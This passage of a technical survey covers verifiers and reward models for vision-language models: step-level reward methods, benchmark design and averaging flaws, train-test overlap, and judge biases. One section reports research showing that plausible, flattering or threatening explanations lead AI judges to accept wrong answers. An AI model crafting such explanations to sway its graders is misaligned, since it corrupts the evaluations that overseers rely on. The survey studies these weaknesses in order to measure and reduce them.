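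In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) report a score of 69.2 for a verifier that reasons before it scores. They trained it with supervised fine-tuning on 5,500 labels with written reasoning, then with reinforcement learning on 40,000 examples without written reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to help a verifier find errors, and VRPRM needed much less data than VisualPRM.

Scores can depend on each paper's scoring rules. Ong and colleagues count a step as correct if "+" is more probable than "−", while *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) requires a score above 0.8 and pools all the steps to calculate its overall result.

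### Matching steps to a reference

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, train a policy with step-level rewards but don't run a verifier during training. For each problem, they keep the steps that VisualPRM's data labels correct in one reference solution. The policy marks a result for every step, and a program compares these results, in order, with the reference. No reference result can match twice. The reward is

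0.10F + 0.25A + 0.75A × S × (1 + 0.15C),

where F is 1 for the right format, A is 1 for a correct answer, S is the share of steps that match, and C is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the final answer.

Suppose the reference solution for the triangle has the results 75°, 65° and 115°. A solution with exactly these steps earns 1.21. The solution with the misread angle matches the reference only at 115°, one step in four, and earns 0.57. A reward based only on the final answer would be the same for both.

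The rule can also penalise good reasoning. A solution might first calculate that angles B and C add up to 140° and then proceed correctly. Because 140° isn't in the reference, the reward falls to 1.00. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Because the references come from VisualPRM's data, they may also contain false steps that looked correct due to lucky continuations.

A wrong final answer sets A to zero, which removes all credit for the steps. This stops a policy from earning rewards for plausible steps that end in a wrong answer, but it loses one of the main benefits of step-level feedback. If all eight sampled solutions to a hard problem are wrong, the reward can't give extra credit to the one that stayed correct longest.

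StructReward also trains the policy to judge solutions. After each update, it turns the policy's solutions into examples for judging whether an answer is correct, and into preference pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. A language model makes more pairs by rewriting exactly one step of a correct solution, and the policy learns to find the changed step.

The full method raised the average accuracy of three Qwen3-VL models across four benchmarks by 3.6 to 4.4 points. The contribution of matching steps to this gain is unknown, because every version that Li and colleagues trained included the structured reward. Removing the rewritten steps lowered the 4B model's accuracy by 1.4 points, and removing the other judging examples lowered it by 0.9. The results come from single runs, and one baseline looks odd because the original 4B model scores 46.8% on MathVerse, below the 2B model's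 52.1%.

### Separate visual, logical and contextual checks

VERDICT scores reasoning steps without labels or training. The policy proposes several versions of its next step, and three VLM judges score each from 0 to 1. The visual judge checks the step against the image, the logical judge checks that it follows from the earlier steps, and the contextual judge checks that it addresses the question.

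Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, argue that averaging the scores would hide disagreement, since 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 have the same average as three scores of 0.7. They first adjust each judge's score towards the others':

adjusted score = (average of the other two adjusted scores + λ × original score) / (1 + λ)

A larger λ reduces how much a judge's score is adjusted. λ is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the contextual judge. A step passes if the adjusted scores average more than 0.6 and differ from that average by less than 0.1 on average.

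With original scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, the adjusted scores are about 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77. Their average distance from the mean is 0.11, so the step fails, while a step with three scores of 0.7 passes. A step can still pass with a lot of disagreement, as this one would have if the logical judge had given 0.35. Sinha and colleagues state that the adjustment never changes the average, but in this example the average rises from 0.70 to 0.71 because the equations preserve an average weighted by λ.

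If the visual judge scored the misread angle 0.3 and the other judges scored it 0.9, VERDICT would reject step 1 before the policy could build on it. If step 1 passed, steps 2 and 3 would look sound, because the judges treat all earlier steps as correct.

The visual judge may also make the same mistake as the policy. In an earlier version of the work, *A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (2026), all three judges and the policy are Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different prompts. Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, by 2.4 to 6.0 points on five and by 22.2 on CV-Bench-2D. The CV-Bench-2D gain probably reflects a poor baseline, since two trained critics also gained 18 and 20 points there, and the later paper reports a largest gain of 5.95 points. LLaVA-Critic helped on most benchmarks but lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on 3DSRBench, a test of spatial reasoning.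 Answering with the three judges took 3.8 times as long as with the policy alone.

### Ranking solutions that are all correct

Jia and colleagues add a ranking to the reward for correct answers. The policy samples eight solutions, and a program checks their final answers. A text-only language model, gpt-oss-20b, then ranks the correct solutions by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed.

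Each correct solution gets one point for every other correct solution ranked below it and half a point for each tie, and this total is divided by the number of other correct solutions. Suppose A ranks first, B and C tie for second, and D ranks last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the average gives adjustments of +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, which change the usual reward of 1 to 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong solutions still get a reward of 0.

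To measure the effect, Jia and colleagues use reliability-conditioned accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct minus the share that are correct but inconsistent with their reasoning. An answer is inconsistent if the reasoning supports a different conclusion or doesn't justify the answer. These are averages over five benchmarks, in percent:

| Reward used to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Correct | Correct but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
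|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Correct answer only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| Answer and step verifier | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| Answer and a separate score for each solution | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| Answer and ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

Rewarding only correct answers increased the number of correct answers but not the number of reliable ones. Ranking scored 7.3 points higher on reliability-conditioned accuracy, the stricter measure, with 2.3 points coming from additional correct answers and 5.0 from fewer inconsistencies. About half of this lead depends on when training stopped, because accuracy on this measure under the answer-only reward peaked at about 51.2% early in training and then fell.

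The step verifier in this comparison was Ong and colleagues' 7B model. It limited inconsistency but barely improved accuracy. Jia and colleagues attribute the small accuracy gain to the policy's solutions becoming unlike the verifier's training data. They also averaged the step verdicts, a method Ong and colleagues had found less effective than scoring the whole solution.

gpt-oss-20b can't see the image, so it couldn't detect that angle B is 75°, though it could penalise the unexplained jump from 110° to 115°. The judge that measures inconsistency can't see the image either, so a right answer counts as reliable even when it follows by consistent reasoning from a misread figure. The judge can also wrongly report an inconsistency when the answer is a letter whose meaning appears only in the image.

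### Step labels or comparisons

These methods differ in what they learn from and in whether they can check the image:

| Method | Supervision | Checks the image | What it adds to one verdict on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM | Step labels from continuations | Yes | Finds steps after which the policy is unlikely to succeed |
| Verifiers by Ong and colleagues | Step labels from o4-mini | Yes | Separates misreadings from faulty reasoning |
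| StructReward | Reference steps, plus preference pairs for judging | No | Finds intermediate results that differ from the reference |
| VERDICT | None | Yes | Finds steps on which the visual, logical and contextual judges disagree |
| Groupwise ranking | Comparisons of correct solutions | No | Separates well-supported correct answers from poorly supported ones |

A preference between two complete solutions can't identify the faulty step unless the solutions differ in only one step, as in StructReward's rewritten pairs. Comparisons are still useful for judging how well a solution explains its answer, because that is a matter of degree and hard to capture by marking each step correct or incorrect.

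## Measuring verifiers on hallucination and reasoning

Most published accuracy figures for verifiers come from benchmarks of preference pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the verifier picks the answer labeled as better.

These benchmarks differ in which pairs they include, who labeled the pairs and how the results are averaged. These differences can change a verifier's score by more than most training improvements do.

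| Benchmark | Pairs | Contents | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | 749 hallucination, 318 reasoning, 183 general | Existing datasets and GPT-4o drafts, with human checks |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211, of which 4,711 are public | Long answers, knowledge, maths, coding, safety, short visual questions | Human annotators for 46% of pairs, existing labels and automatic tests for the rest |
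| MM-RLHF benchmark | 170 | Answers from the MM-RLHF dataset | Human rankings |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 | Generated images, edited images, mixed text and images, reasoning | Human preferences |

### VL-RewardBench

Li and colleagues built VL-RewardBench mostly from existing preference data. The general questions come from VLFeedback and WildVision, and the hallucination pairs from POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. Most pairs in these datasets are easy for a strong judge: on a random sample with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95%. Li and colleagues therefore used four small VLMs, each with about 7 billion parameters, to find harder ones:

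1. Each small VLM judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and its majority verdict counted.
2. Li and colleagues kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong.
3. Three of the authors checked these pairs, at about 65 seconds each. They removed wrong labels, poor images and pairs that differed only in style. Two more authors reviewed what was left, which came to 932 pairs.

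They also tagged 895 pairs by type of error. The error concerned whether an object was present in 59% of these pairs, recognition (such as reading text or identifying a scene) in 21%, attributes in 8%, and counts in 7%. The benchmark therefore mainly tests object presence, which is also what VL-GenRM's detectors check.

For the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered university-level problems from MMMU-Pro and maths problems with diagrams from MathVerse. Li and colleagues paired answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o drafted a preference for each pair, and the researchers checked these drafts against the known answers. If both answers were right, they preferred the one with more complete and logical steps. This left 318 of 1,204 pairs, without any filtering by small VLMs.

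That difference in selection weakens the paper's best-known finding, that VLM judges fail more at perception than at reasoning. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the object-presence pairs, while the average error rate on reasoning was 41.8%. But the perception pairs were selected because small VLMs misjudged them, and this filter wasn't applied to the reasoning pairs. The strongest judges hardly show the pattern. GPT-4o scored 67.6% on hallucination and 70.5% on reasoning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher on hallucination (72.5%) than on reasoning (64.2%). Perception may still be the weaker skill, but a fair comparison would need the same filter for both categories.

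Some labels are also open to dispute. On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, that would mean agreeing on 85% of pairs.

### How a judge can score below 50%

Qwen2-VL-7B scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs and 31.6% on the general ones. Random guessing would score about 50%, so Qwen2-VL-7B systematically chose the wrong answer. Reversing all its verdicts would give 80.9% on the hallucination pairs, almost as good as VL-GenRM's 82.4%.

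The filter explains this, because Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four small models it used, so every general and hallucination pair is one the model had already misjudged. It presumably avoided a score of zero because its verdicts vary between runs. On the reasoning pairs, which didn't go through the filter, it scored 51.1%. Models that weren't used in the filter also scored low on hallucination, including Phi-3.5-Vision at 22.4% and Pixtral-12B at 25.9%, so small VLMs seem to often prefer the same wrong answers.

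Li and colleagues had each model judge every pair five times and took the majority verdict, which pushes low scores lower. If a judge's errors are independent, its majority verdict is right only 32% of the time on a pair it judges correctly 40% of the time, and 68% of the time on a pair it judges correctly 60% of the time.

This may explain a result that surprised Li and colleagues. Going from one judgement to five lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-72B by 1.7 points and of Molmo-72B by 2.6, while GPT-4o improved from 60.3% to 62.7% with seven judgements. They suggest that methods that use extra computation may not transfer well from text to images. But voting would produce the same mix of gains and losses on any set of pairs where some judges are usually right and others are usually wrong.

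A baseline below 50% also makes improvements easy to overstate. Any training that makes a judge less like the four filter models will raise its score, even if its verdicts become random. Random verdicts would beat the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B by almost 22 points overall. Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic on the pairs where they could extract scores. Critic training raised the 7B model's score by 14.7 points to 52.9% when it graded answers separately, and by 9.2 points to 47.4% when it compared them. These gains are large, but both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

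The filter may especially lower the scores of larger models from the same families as the models used in it. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 39.5% on VL-RewardBench, 26 points below GPT-4o. On Multimodal RewardBench, Qiu and colleagues list Qwen2-VL-72B at 70.9% and GPT-4o at 70.8%. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but Qwen2-VL-72B probably shares some weaknesses with the 7B version used to help choose the pairs.

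### Multimodal RewardBench

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) designed *Multimodal RewardBench* to cover knowledge, coding and safety as well as general questions. One prompt shows a traffic light and asks how many directions a waiting car could take when the light turns green. The better answer gives three directions and cites the arrows on a sign, while the other gives two.

For general questions, two VLMs drawn at random from a pool of six answered each prompt. Three annotators judged whether each answer was correct and which was better. If only one answer was correct, the two formed a correctness pair. Otherwise, the annotators' preference decided the label. Yasunaga and colleagues told the annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, which raised the rate of unanimous correctness judgements from 61% to 75%.

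For knowledge and maths, Yasunaga and colleagues had one model answer each question 10 times, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because both answers came from the same model, it is harder for a judge to rely on style. Experts then checked the reasoning behind the right answers, at a cost of $250 an hour, and about 40% of the examples failed. A benchmark based only on final answers would have marked all of those flawed solutions as better.

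Experts annotated only 2,421 of the benchmark's 5,211 pairs, although Yasunaga and colleagues describe the whole benchmark as expert-annotated. Each of the 1,200 visual question-answering pairs contains a correct short answer and an incorrect one. In the 300 LaTeX pairs, the better answer is the original source code for a screenshot, and the worse one is a VLM's attempt to reproduce it. A judge that can recognise model-written code might do well on these without looking closely at the screenshot.

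### A safety score that depends on answer length

The safety category originally had 500 pairs that ask whether a meme is hateful and 508 that test for bias. Yasunaga and colleagues couldn't release the meme pairs because of the memes' licence. A typical bias prompt shows a person and asks whether they are rich or poor. The correct answer is "unclear", because you can't tell from a photograph.

The correct answer is of the same kind in every bias pair, so a model's preference for one kind of answer can determine its result on nearly all of them. Llama-3.2-11B scored 20.9% and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 20.1%, apparently because they preferred definite answers.

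Answer length can have an equally large effect. Li and colleagues, in their work on linear heads (not VL-RewardBench), use it to explain why their 2B head scored 99.8% on the bias pairs and their 8B head scored 18.7%. In an earlier experiment with related heads, the correlation between score and answer length was −0.57 for the smaller model and +0.44 for the larger one. The 2B head's higher score therefore doesn't show that the smaller model is less prejudiced.

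Length may not be the full explanation. "Unclear" is no shorter than "rich" or "poor", so a preference for short answers shouldn't help with the example above. The actual pairs may use different wording, or the heads may also respond to something else that distinguishes the answers.

There are enough bias pairs to change the ranking. Over all the public pairs, the 2B head scored 70.8% and the 8B head 65.9%. With both safety and visual question answering left out, the 8B head leads, averaging 65.8% against 60.2% for the 2B head.

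Published scores on this benchmark also use different averages. Yasunaga and colleagues report 71.5% for GPT-4o over all 5,211 pairs. Li and colleagues recalculated this as 72.8% for the 4,711 public pairs. Qiu and colleagues list 70.8%, which matches an unweighted average of the scores on the seven types of pair left when memes are excluded. In that average, the 508 bias pairs count as much as the 1,200 visual question-answering pairs, so a judge that improved from 20% to 100% on bias alone would gain more than 11 points overall.

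### Small samples and strict scores

The MM-RLHF benchmark's stricter score is the share of examples where the verifier gets every pair right. A score well below 50% can still be better than chance, because a random order is completely right one time in six with three answers and one time in 24 with four.

With only about 46 examples, each one counts for 2.2 points. The margin of error is roughly 6 points either way for the share of pairs and 14 for the strict score. Qiu and colleagues report that their verifier, Proxy-GRM, got 82.9% of pairs right and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 82.4%, a difference of one pair. On the strict score, Claude led by 65.2% to 56.5%, or four examples.

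The MM-RLHF paper reports that GPT-4o judged 74% of pairs and 50% of examples correctly on this benchmark, but Qiu and colleagues list 58.2% and 26.0%. A different version of GPT-4o or a different prompt could explain the gap. A new verifier's lead over GPT-4o therefore depends heavily on which GPT-4o scores its developers use as the baseline.

Multimodal RewardBench 2, from December 2025, is larger, with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. It tests pairwise judges with the answers in both orders, so a judge can't benefit from favouring one position. Only the reasoning task resembles the work of most verifiers discussed here, since the others concern images that a model has generated or edited. Formatting also affects scores on this benchmark. When Li and colleagues put the prompt and answer into a single user message, instead of presenting the answer as the model's own turn, their text-trained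 heads lost 2 to 3 points on reasoning.

### Two averages for the same results

VL-RewardBench has four times as many hallucination pairs as general ones, so the choice of average matters. These are the main results for VL-GenRM from Zhang and colleagues, next to GPT-4o's:

| | General (183 pairs) | Hallucination (749) | Reasoning (318) | Every pair counts equally | Every category counts equally |
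|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-GenRM | 54.6 | 82.4 | 58.8 | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| VL-GenRM's lead | 5.5 | 14.8 | −11.7 | 6.5 | 2.9 |

VL-GenRM's two averages come from

(183 × 54.6 + 749 × 82.4 + 318 × 58.8) / 1,250 = 72.3

and

(54.6 + 82.4 + 58.8) / 3 = 65.3.

VL-GenRM's score drops 7 points when the categories count equally, because its best category then makes up a third of the total instead of 60%. GPT-4o's scores are more even across categories, so it drops only 3.4 points, and VL-GenRM's lead over it shrinks by more than half.

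The benchmark's creators recommend the category average and Zhang and colleagues report the overall average, but neither suits every purpose. For a developer judging only hallucination and reasoning pairs like these, GPT-4o would be the better choice if more than about 56% of the pairs tested reasoning.

The category average is also noisier because each general pair counts about four times as much as a hallucination pair. If the two models' errors are independent, the 2.9-point lead has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it could be chance. The 6.5-point lead is about 3.5 times its standard error. The alternative results in the VL-GenRM paper's appendix (51.9, 81.4 and 54.4) give a category average of 62.6%, almost the same as GPT-4o's.

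### Test pairs in the training data

Because VL-RewardBench reuses public preference datasets, training on those datasets may mean training on test data. Li and colleagues, who trained the linear heads, checked for overlap by computing a 256-bit fingerprint of each image. They counted two images as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in 10 bits or fewer, and they also looked for identical prompts. Of the 1,247 pairs they count in the benchmark, 326 (26%) overlap with RLAIF-V. The origin of these pairs suggests that they are all in the hallucination category, in which case they make up 44% of it.

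These 326 pairs weren't necessarily easy, even though models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80% on them. A head trained on one-word caption edits scored 74.7% on the other 921 pairs, where the fine-tuned models had no lead, but its overall score implies only about 60% on the 326. Only 18 pairs in Multimodal RewardBench overlap with RLAIF-V, so the problem is much smaller there.

In their own check of VL-GenRM's training data against VL-RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues compared only text. They joined each prompt to its answer and converted the result into a list of word weights with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in others. For each training example, they then found the most similar text in VL-RewardBench. They plotted these similarities beside the same measurements for RLHF-V.

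RLHF-V is a useful comparison because some of the benchmark's pairs come from it, so it shows what real overlap looks like. A clear difference from RLHF-V would be good evidence that Zhang and colleagues hadn't trained on large numbers of copied pairs. It wouldn't rule out a few copies, which could be impossible to see in a plot of thousands of examples. The check also can't detect a photograph that appears in both sets with different text. Running the image fingerprints on VL-GenRM's data would find such photographs, and reporting a separate score on the 921 pairs would address the same problem for any verifier trained on RLAIF-V.

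### Scoring the critique itself

Preference benchmarks score only the verdict, so a verifier could reject the deer description merely for leaving out the tail and still get full marks.

*VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three tasks: evaluating each reasoning step, assessing the result, and critique, which means analysing the errors in a whole chain of reasoning and then correcting them. VisualProcessBench covers the first task, and the four preference benchmarks mostly cover the second.

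A test of critiques has to measure at least two things, the share of real errors a critic finds and the share of its objections that are correct, because a critic can find more real errors just by raising more objections. If an answer has one error and a critic lists ten, including the real one, it has found every error, but 90% of its objections are false, and a person using the critique would waste time checking them. Asking for a correction adds a third test, since a critic can detect that "deer" is wrong without recognising that the animal is a zebra.

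### Current standings

Qiu and colleagues published one of the most complete recent comparisons in March 2026:

| Model | Released | VL-RewardBench, all pairs | VL-RewardBench, category average | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF benchmark, pairs | MM-RLHF benchmark, every pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-GRM | March 2026 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 85.6 | 82.9 | 56.5 |
| R1-Reward | 2025 | 71.9 | 71.4 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 54.3 |
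| IXC-2.5-Reward | 2025 | 65.8 | 70.0 | 66.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 65.8 | 62.4 | 70.8 | 58.2 | 26.0 |

Proxy-GRM's training data include RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, both of which supplied pairs to VL-RewardBench. Unless Qiu and colleagues removed the shared pairs, Proxy-GRM's 75.2% on that benchmark is probably too high. R1-Reward's figures are also doubtful because *DT2IT-MRM* retested the model and reports a score close to chance.

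Two other trained verifiers score higher on VL-RewardBench. BaseReward (2025) reports 82.2%, the highest for a single model, but that figure doesn't match the paper's own category scores, and BaseReward's training data also included RLAIF-V. MSRL (2026) has a category average of 75.9%, 2 points above Proxy-GRM's.

It is harder to tell how trained verifiers compare with current frontier models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are still the usual baselines, but their scores date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. The leaderboard on the benchmark's project page, *VLRewardBench* (2025), is dated May 2025. The most recent frontier result in these comparisons is for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. It scored 76.3% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, effectively tied with MJ1 at 77.0%.

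## How text misleads verifiers that should look at the image

A verifier can choose the right answer without using the image, and it can read the image correctly and still choose the wrong answer. If a verifier prefers the deer description to the zebra description, there are three possible reasons:

1. It never needed the image. Wording alone usually separated good answers from bad ones in its training data, so it learned to compare wording.
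2. It misread the image and took the stripes for spots.
3. It saw the stripes, but preferred the deer description because that text was more detailed or better argued.

Two tests help tell these apart. Removing the image shows how much the verdicts depend on it, and asking the model directly which animal is in the photograph shows whether it can recognise a zebra.

### Judging without the image

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, removed the images from two benchmarks and had VLMs compare the answers anyway. They had first corrected labels that they considered wrong, so their figures differ from published ones. These are four of the six models they tested, with accuracy in percent:

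| Model | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |

Adding the image raised the judges' accuracy by at most about 4 points. Zou and colleagues conclude that the judges are nearly blind to images, but the figures don't support so strong a claim. For example, if the image corrects 20 verdicts in 100 and spoils 19, accuracy rises by one point even though the image changed 39 verdicts.

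The MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark is partly responsible. In about 68% of its pairs, people preferred the answer that seemed more informative from the text alone. A rule that always chose that answer would therefore score about 68%, higher than GPT-4o scores with the image.

Judges seem to depend more on the image when they grade one answer at a time. In their study of plausible explanations, Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges. With the real images and no explanations, the judges rejected 42.6% of wrong answers and 25.9% of right ones, a gap of 16.7 points. With blank images, the gap shrank to 5.6 points.

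Training can make verifiers rely more on text. According to Zou and colleagues, *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that multimodal reward models generalise poorly when they learn patterns that exist only in the text of their training data. It addresses this by shifting the training distribution towards examples that require the model to understand image and text together.

One way to make such a shift is to reweight the pairs. A developer could train a second verifier on the same pairs without images, then weight each pair by 1 minus the probability that this text-only verifier gives to the chosen answer. If the text makes the chosen answer easy to guess, and the text-only verifier gives it a probability of 0.95, the pair would get a weight of 0.05. The zebra and deer pair, with a probability near 0.5, would count about ten times as much. But mislabelled pairs would also get high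 weights, because a text-only verifier often disagrees with a wrong label.

### Preferring the more informative answer

Zou and colleagues also studied judges that can read the image but choose the wrong answer. In one VL-RewardBench example, a cat is lying on a black laptop. The better answer describes the cat and mentions the open screen. The other describes the cat's fur "in stark contrast to the silver computer" and mentions its attentive ears. Phi-4-Multimodal, a small VLM from Microsoft, called the laptop black when it described the photograph, but as a judge it chose the second answer and criticised the first for leaving out the laptop's silver colour.

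Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. To measure it, they had GPT-4o decide which of two answers to each question was more informative, without seeing the image. On 100 examples from each benchmark, people agreed with GPT-4o 91% and 94% of the time. The bias is a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is more informative, minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is less informative. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was 85.3% and 26.3% accurate on these two groups, a bias of 59 points. Phi-4-Multimodal had the smallest bias of the models tested, at 29.5 points.

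A preference for longer answers explains some of this. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair without adding information, and kept only the pairs whose lengths then differed by five words or fewer. On these pairs, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Judging prompts may explain some of the rest, since common ones ask about depth and level of detail as well as accuracy.

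The obvious remedy, having the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference, lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy by 1.4 points. Accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the better answer was less informative, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% on the other pairs. The judge had started rejecting true details, such as the position of a no-entry sign, because its own short answer didn't mention them.

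Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, builds a fuller reference:

1. The judge corrects each answer against the image and removes claims that the image doesn't support.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one text, which Zou and colleagues call the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor.

In the cat example, the anchor should keep the attentive ears and change the silver laptop to a black one. BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench. Across eight models and both benchmarks, the gains ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points, and weaker VLMs generally gained less. The method needs no training, but it roughly doubled the time per judgement for the model that Zou and colleagues timed.

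Even with BIRCH, much of the bias remains. GPT-4o still chose the wrong answer in more than half of the pairs where the better answer was less informative. Sometimes the anchor keeps an error from one of the answers. One chart shows 5,200 million likes, but GPT-4o copied the figure of 5.2 million into the anchor from the wrong, more detailed answer. In another case, the anchor was accurate, but the judge still preferred the more detailed answer.

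### Separating misreading from anchoring

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, estimate how many errors come from misreading the image. They take a correct answer and change only what it says about the image, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the reasoning plausible. When the judge fails to prefer the original, they ask the same model the question directly. A wrong reply suggests that the model misread the image, while a correct one suggests that it could see the fact but anchored on the text it was judging.

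| Model | Chose the original (%) | Error, and answered wrongly itself (%) | Error, but answered correctly itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Perception-Judge | 85.7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

More than half of the errors by Qwen and Flex-Judge came on questions that the model could answer. Flex-Judge is a trained judge, so the problem isn't limited to general VLMs with a judging prompt. Splitting the errors this way is approximate, though, because a model can answer a question correctly without noticing the detail that Park and colleagues changed. In that case, the error is one of perception.

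The judges' accuracy was above 80% when the altered answer contained both a false visual claim and faulty reasoning, but dropped by more than 10 points when only the visual claim was false. A test set full of badly argued wrong answers would therefore overstate how well a judge checks the image.

Park and colleagues build the training data for their own judge, Perception-Judge, from chosen answers in MMPR. For each answer, a model generates one version with a false visual claim and another with both a false visual claim and broken reasoning. The judge has to rank the correct answer first, the one with only the visual error second and the one with both errors last. The GRPO reward depends on the ranking's Levenshtein distance from the correct order, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If a ranking is just three labels,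 every wrong order is exactly two edits away, so a nearly correct order would get the same reward as a reversed one.

Further training cut Flex-Judge's anchoring errors by almost half and its misreading errors by less than a third. This is a reasonable result for training that teaches a judge to use the image. But the test answers contain the same kind of edits as the training answers, which could inflate the gain, as with other verifiers trained on one-fact edits. Park and colleagues also report improvements on ordinary judging tasks, including a 15% increase in the accuracy of Flex-Judge's scores for single answers.

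### The same answer with different explanations

The work on informativeness compares answers that differ in content as well as style. Cai and colleagues avoid this by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the explanation attached to it. Their benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), draws on medical images, charts and questions that tend to cause hallucinations.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen VLMs then judged each answer with the image but no reference answer, choosing one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Cai and colleagues count either of the two "incorrect" labels as a rejection. The judges saw each answer in several versions:

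- with no explanation
- with a plain justification of 80 to 100 words, written after the answer
- with a chain of thought, the reasoning that the model generated together with the answer
- with a persuasive rewrite of that reasoning, using one of 41 techniques such as expert endorsement, flattery or threats
- with a vacuous explanation, which only claims that someone has examined the image carefully
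- with a mismatched explanation, taken from another question of the same type.

These are the average rejection rates for the 14 judges, in percent:

| | No explanation | Plain | Chain of thought | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 12.6 |

Ordinary explanations lowered the rate at which verifiers rejected wrong answers by 12.7 to 13.8 points, and deliberate persuasion was no more effective. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric did not correlate with the size of the effect. Threats lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 points, and dense information lowered it by 14.4.

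With a chain of thought, the average judge accepted about 13 more of the 96 wrong answers, but also about 10 more of the 84 right ones. These changes nearly cancelled because the numbers of right and wrong answers were similar, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. If 90% of the answers were wrong, the same acceptance rates would lower accuracy by about 11 points.

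The changes don't cancel out when someone uses the judge to estimate how often a model is right. GPT-5.4 mini was right on 47% of the questions, but the average judge accepted 67% of its answers without a chain of thought and 79% of its answers with one.

Adding an explanation changed even confident verdicts. When a judge had labelled a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation and 10% of the time with a vacuous one.

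### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from its general willingness to accept answers. Suppose a number represents how correct each answer seems to the judge. The numbers for wrong answers form one bell curve, and those for right answers form another that is equally wide but centered on a higher value. The judge accepts any answer whose number is above a cut-off.

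The distance between the centres of the curves is the sensitivity, d′. The position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the centres, is the criterion, c. Both are in standard deviations, and a lower criterion means that the judge accepts more answers. If W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

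c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)].

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) = 0, because half of the curve lies below its centre, and z(0.16) is about −1.

Here is the calculation for Qwen3-VL-32B:

| | No explanation | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, W | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Right answers rejected, R | 27.4% | 8.3% |
| z(W) | −0.16 | −0.89 |
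| z(R) | −0.60 | −1.38 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Criterion, c | −0.38 | −1.14 |

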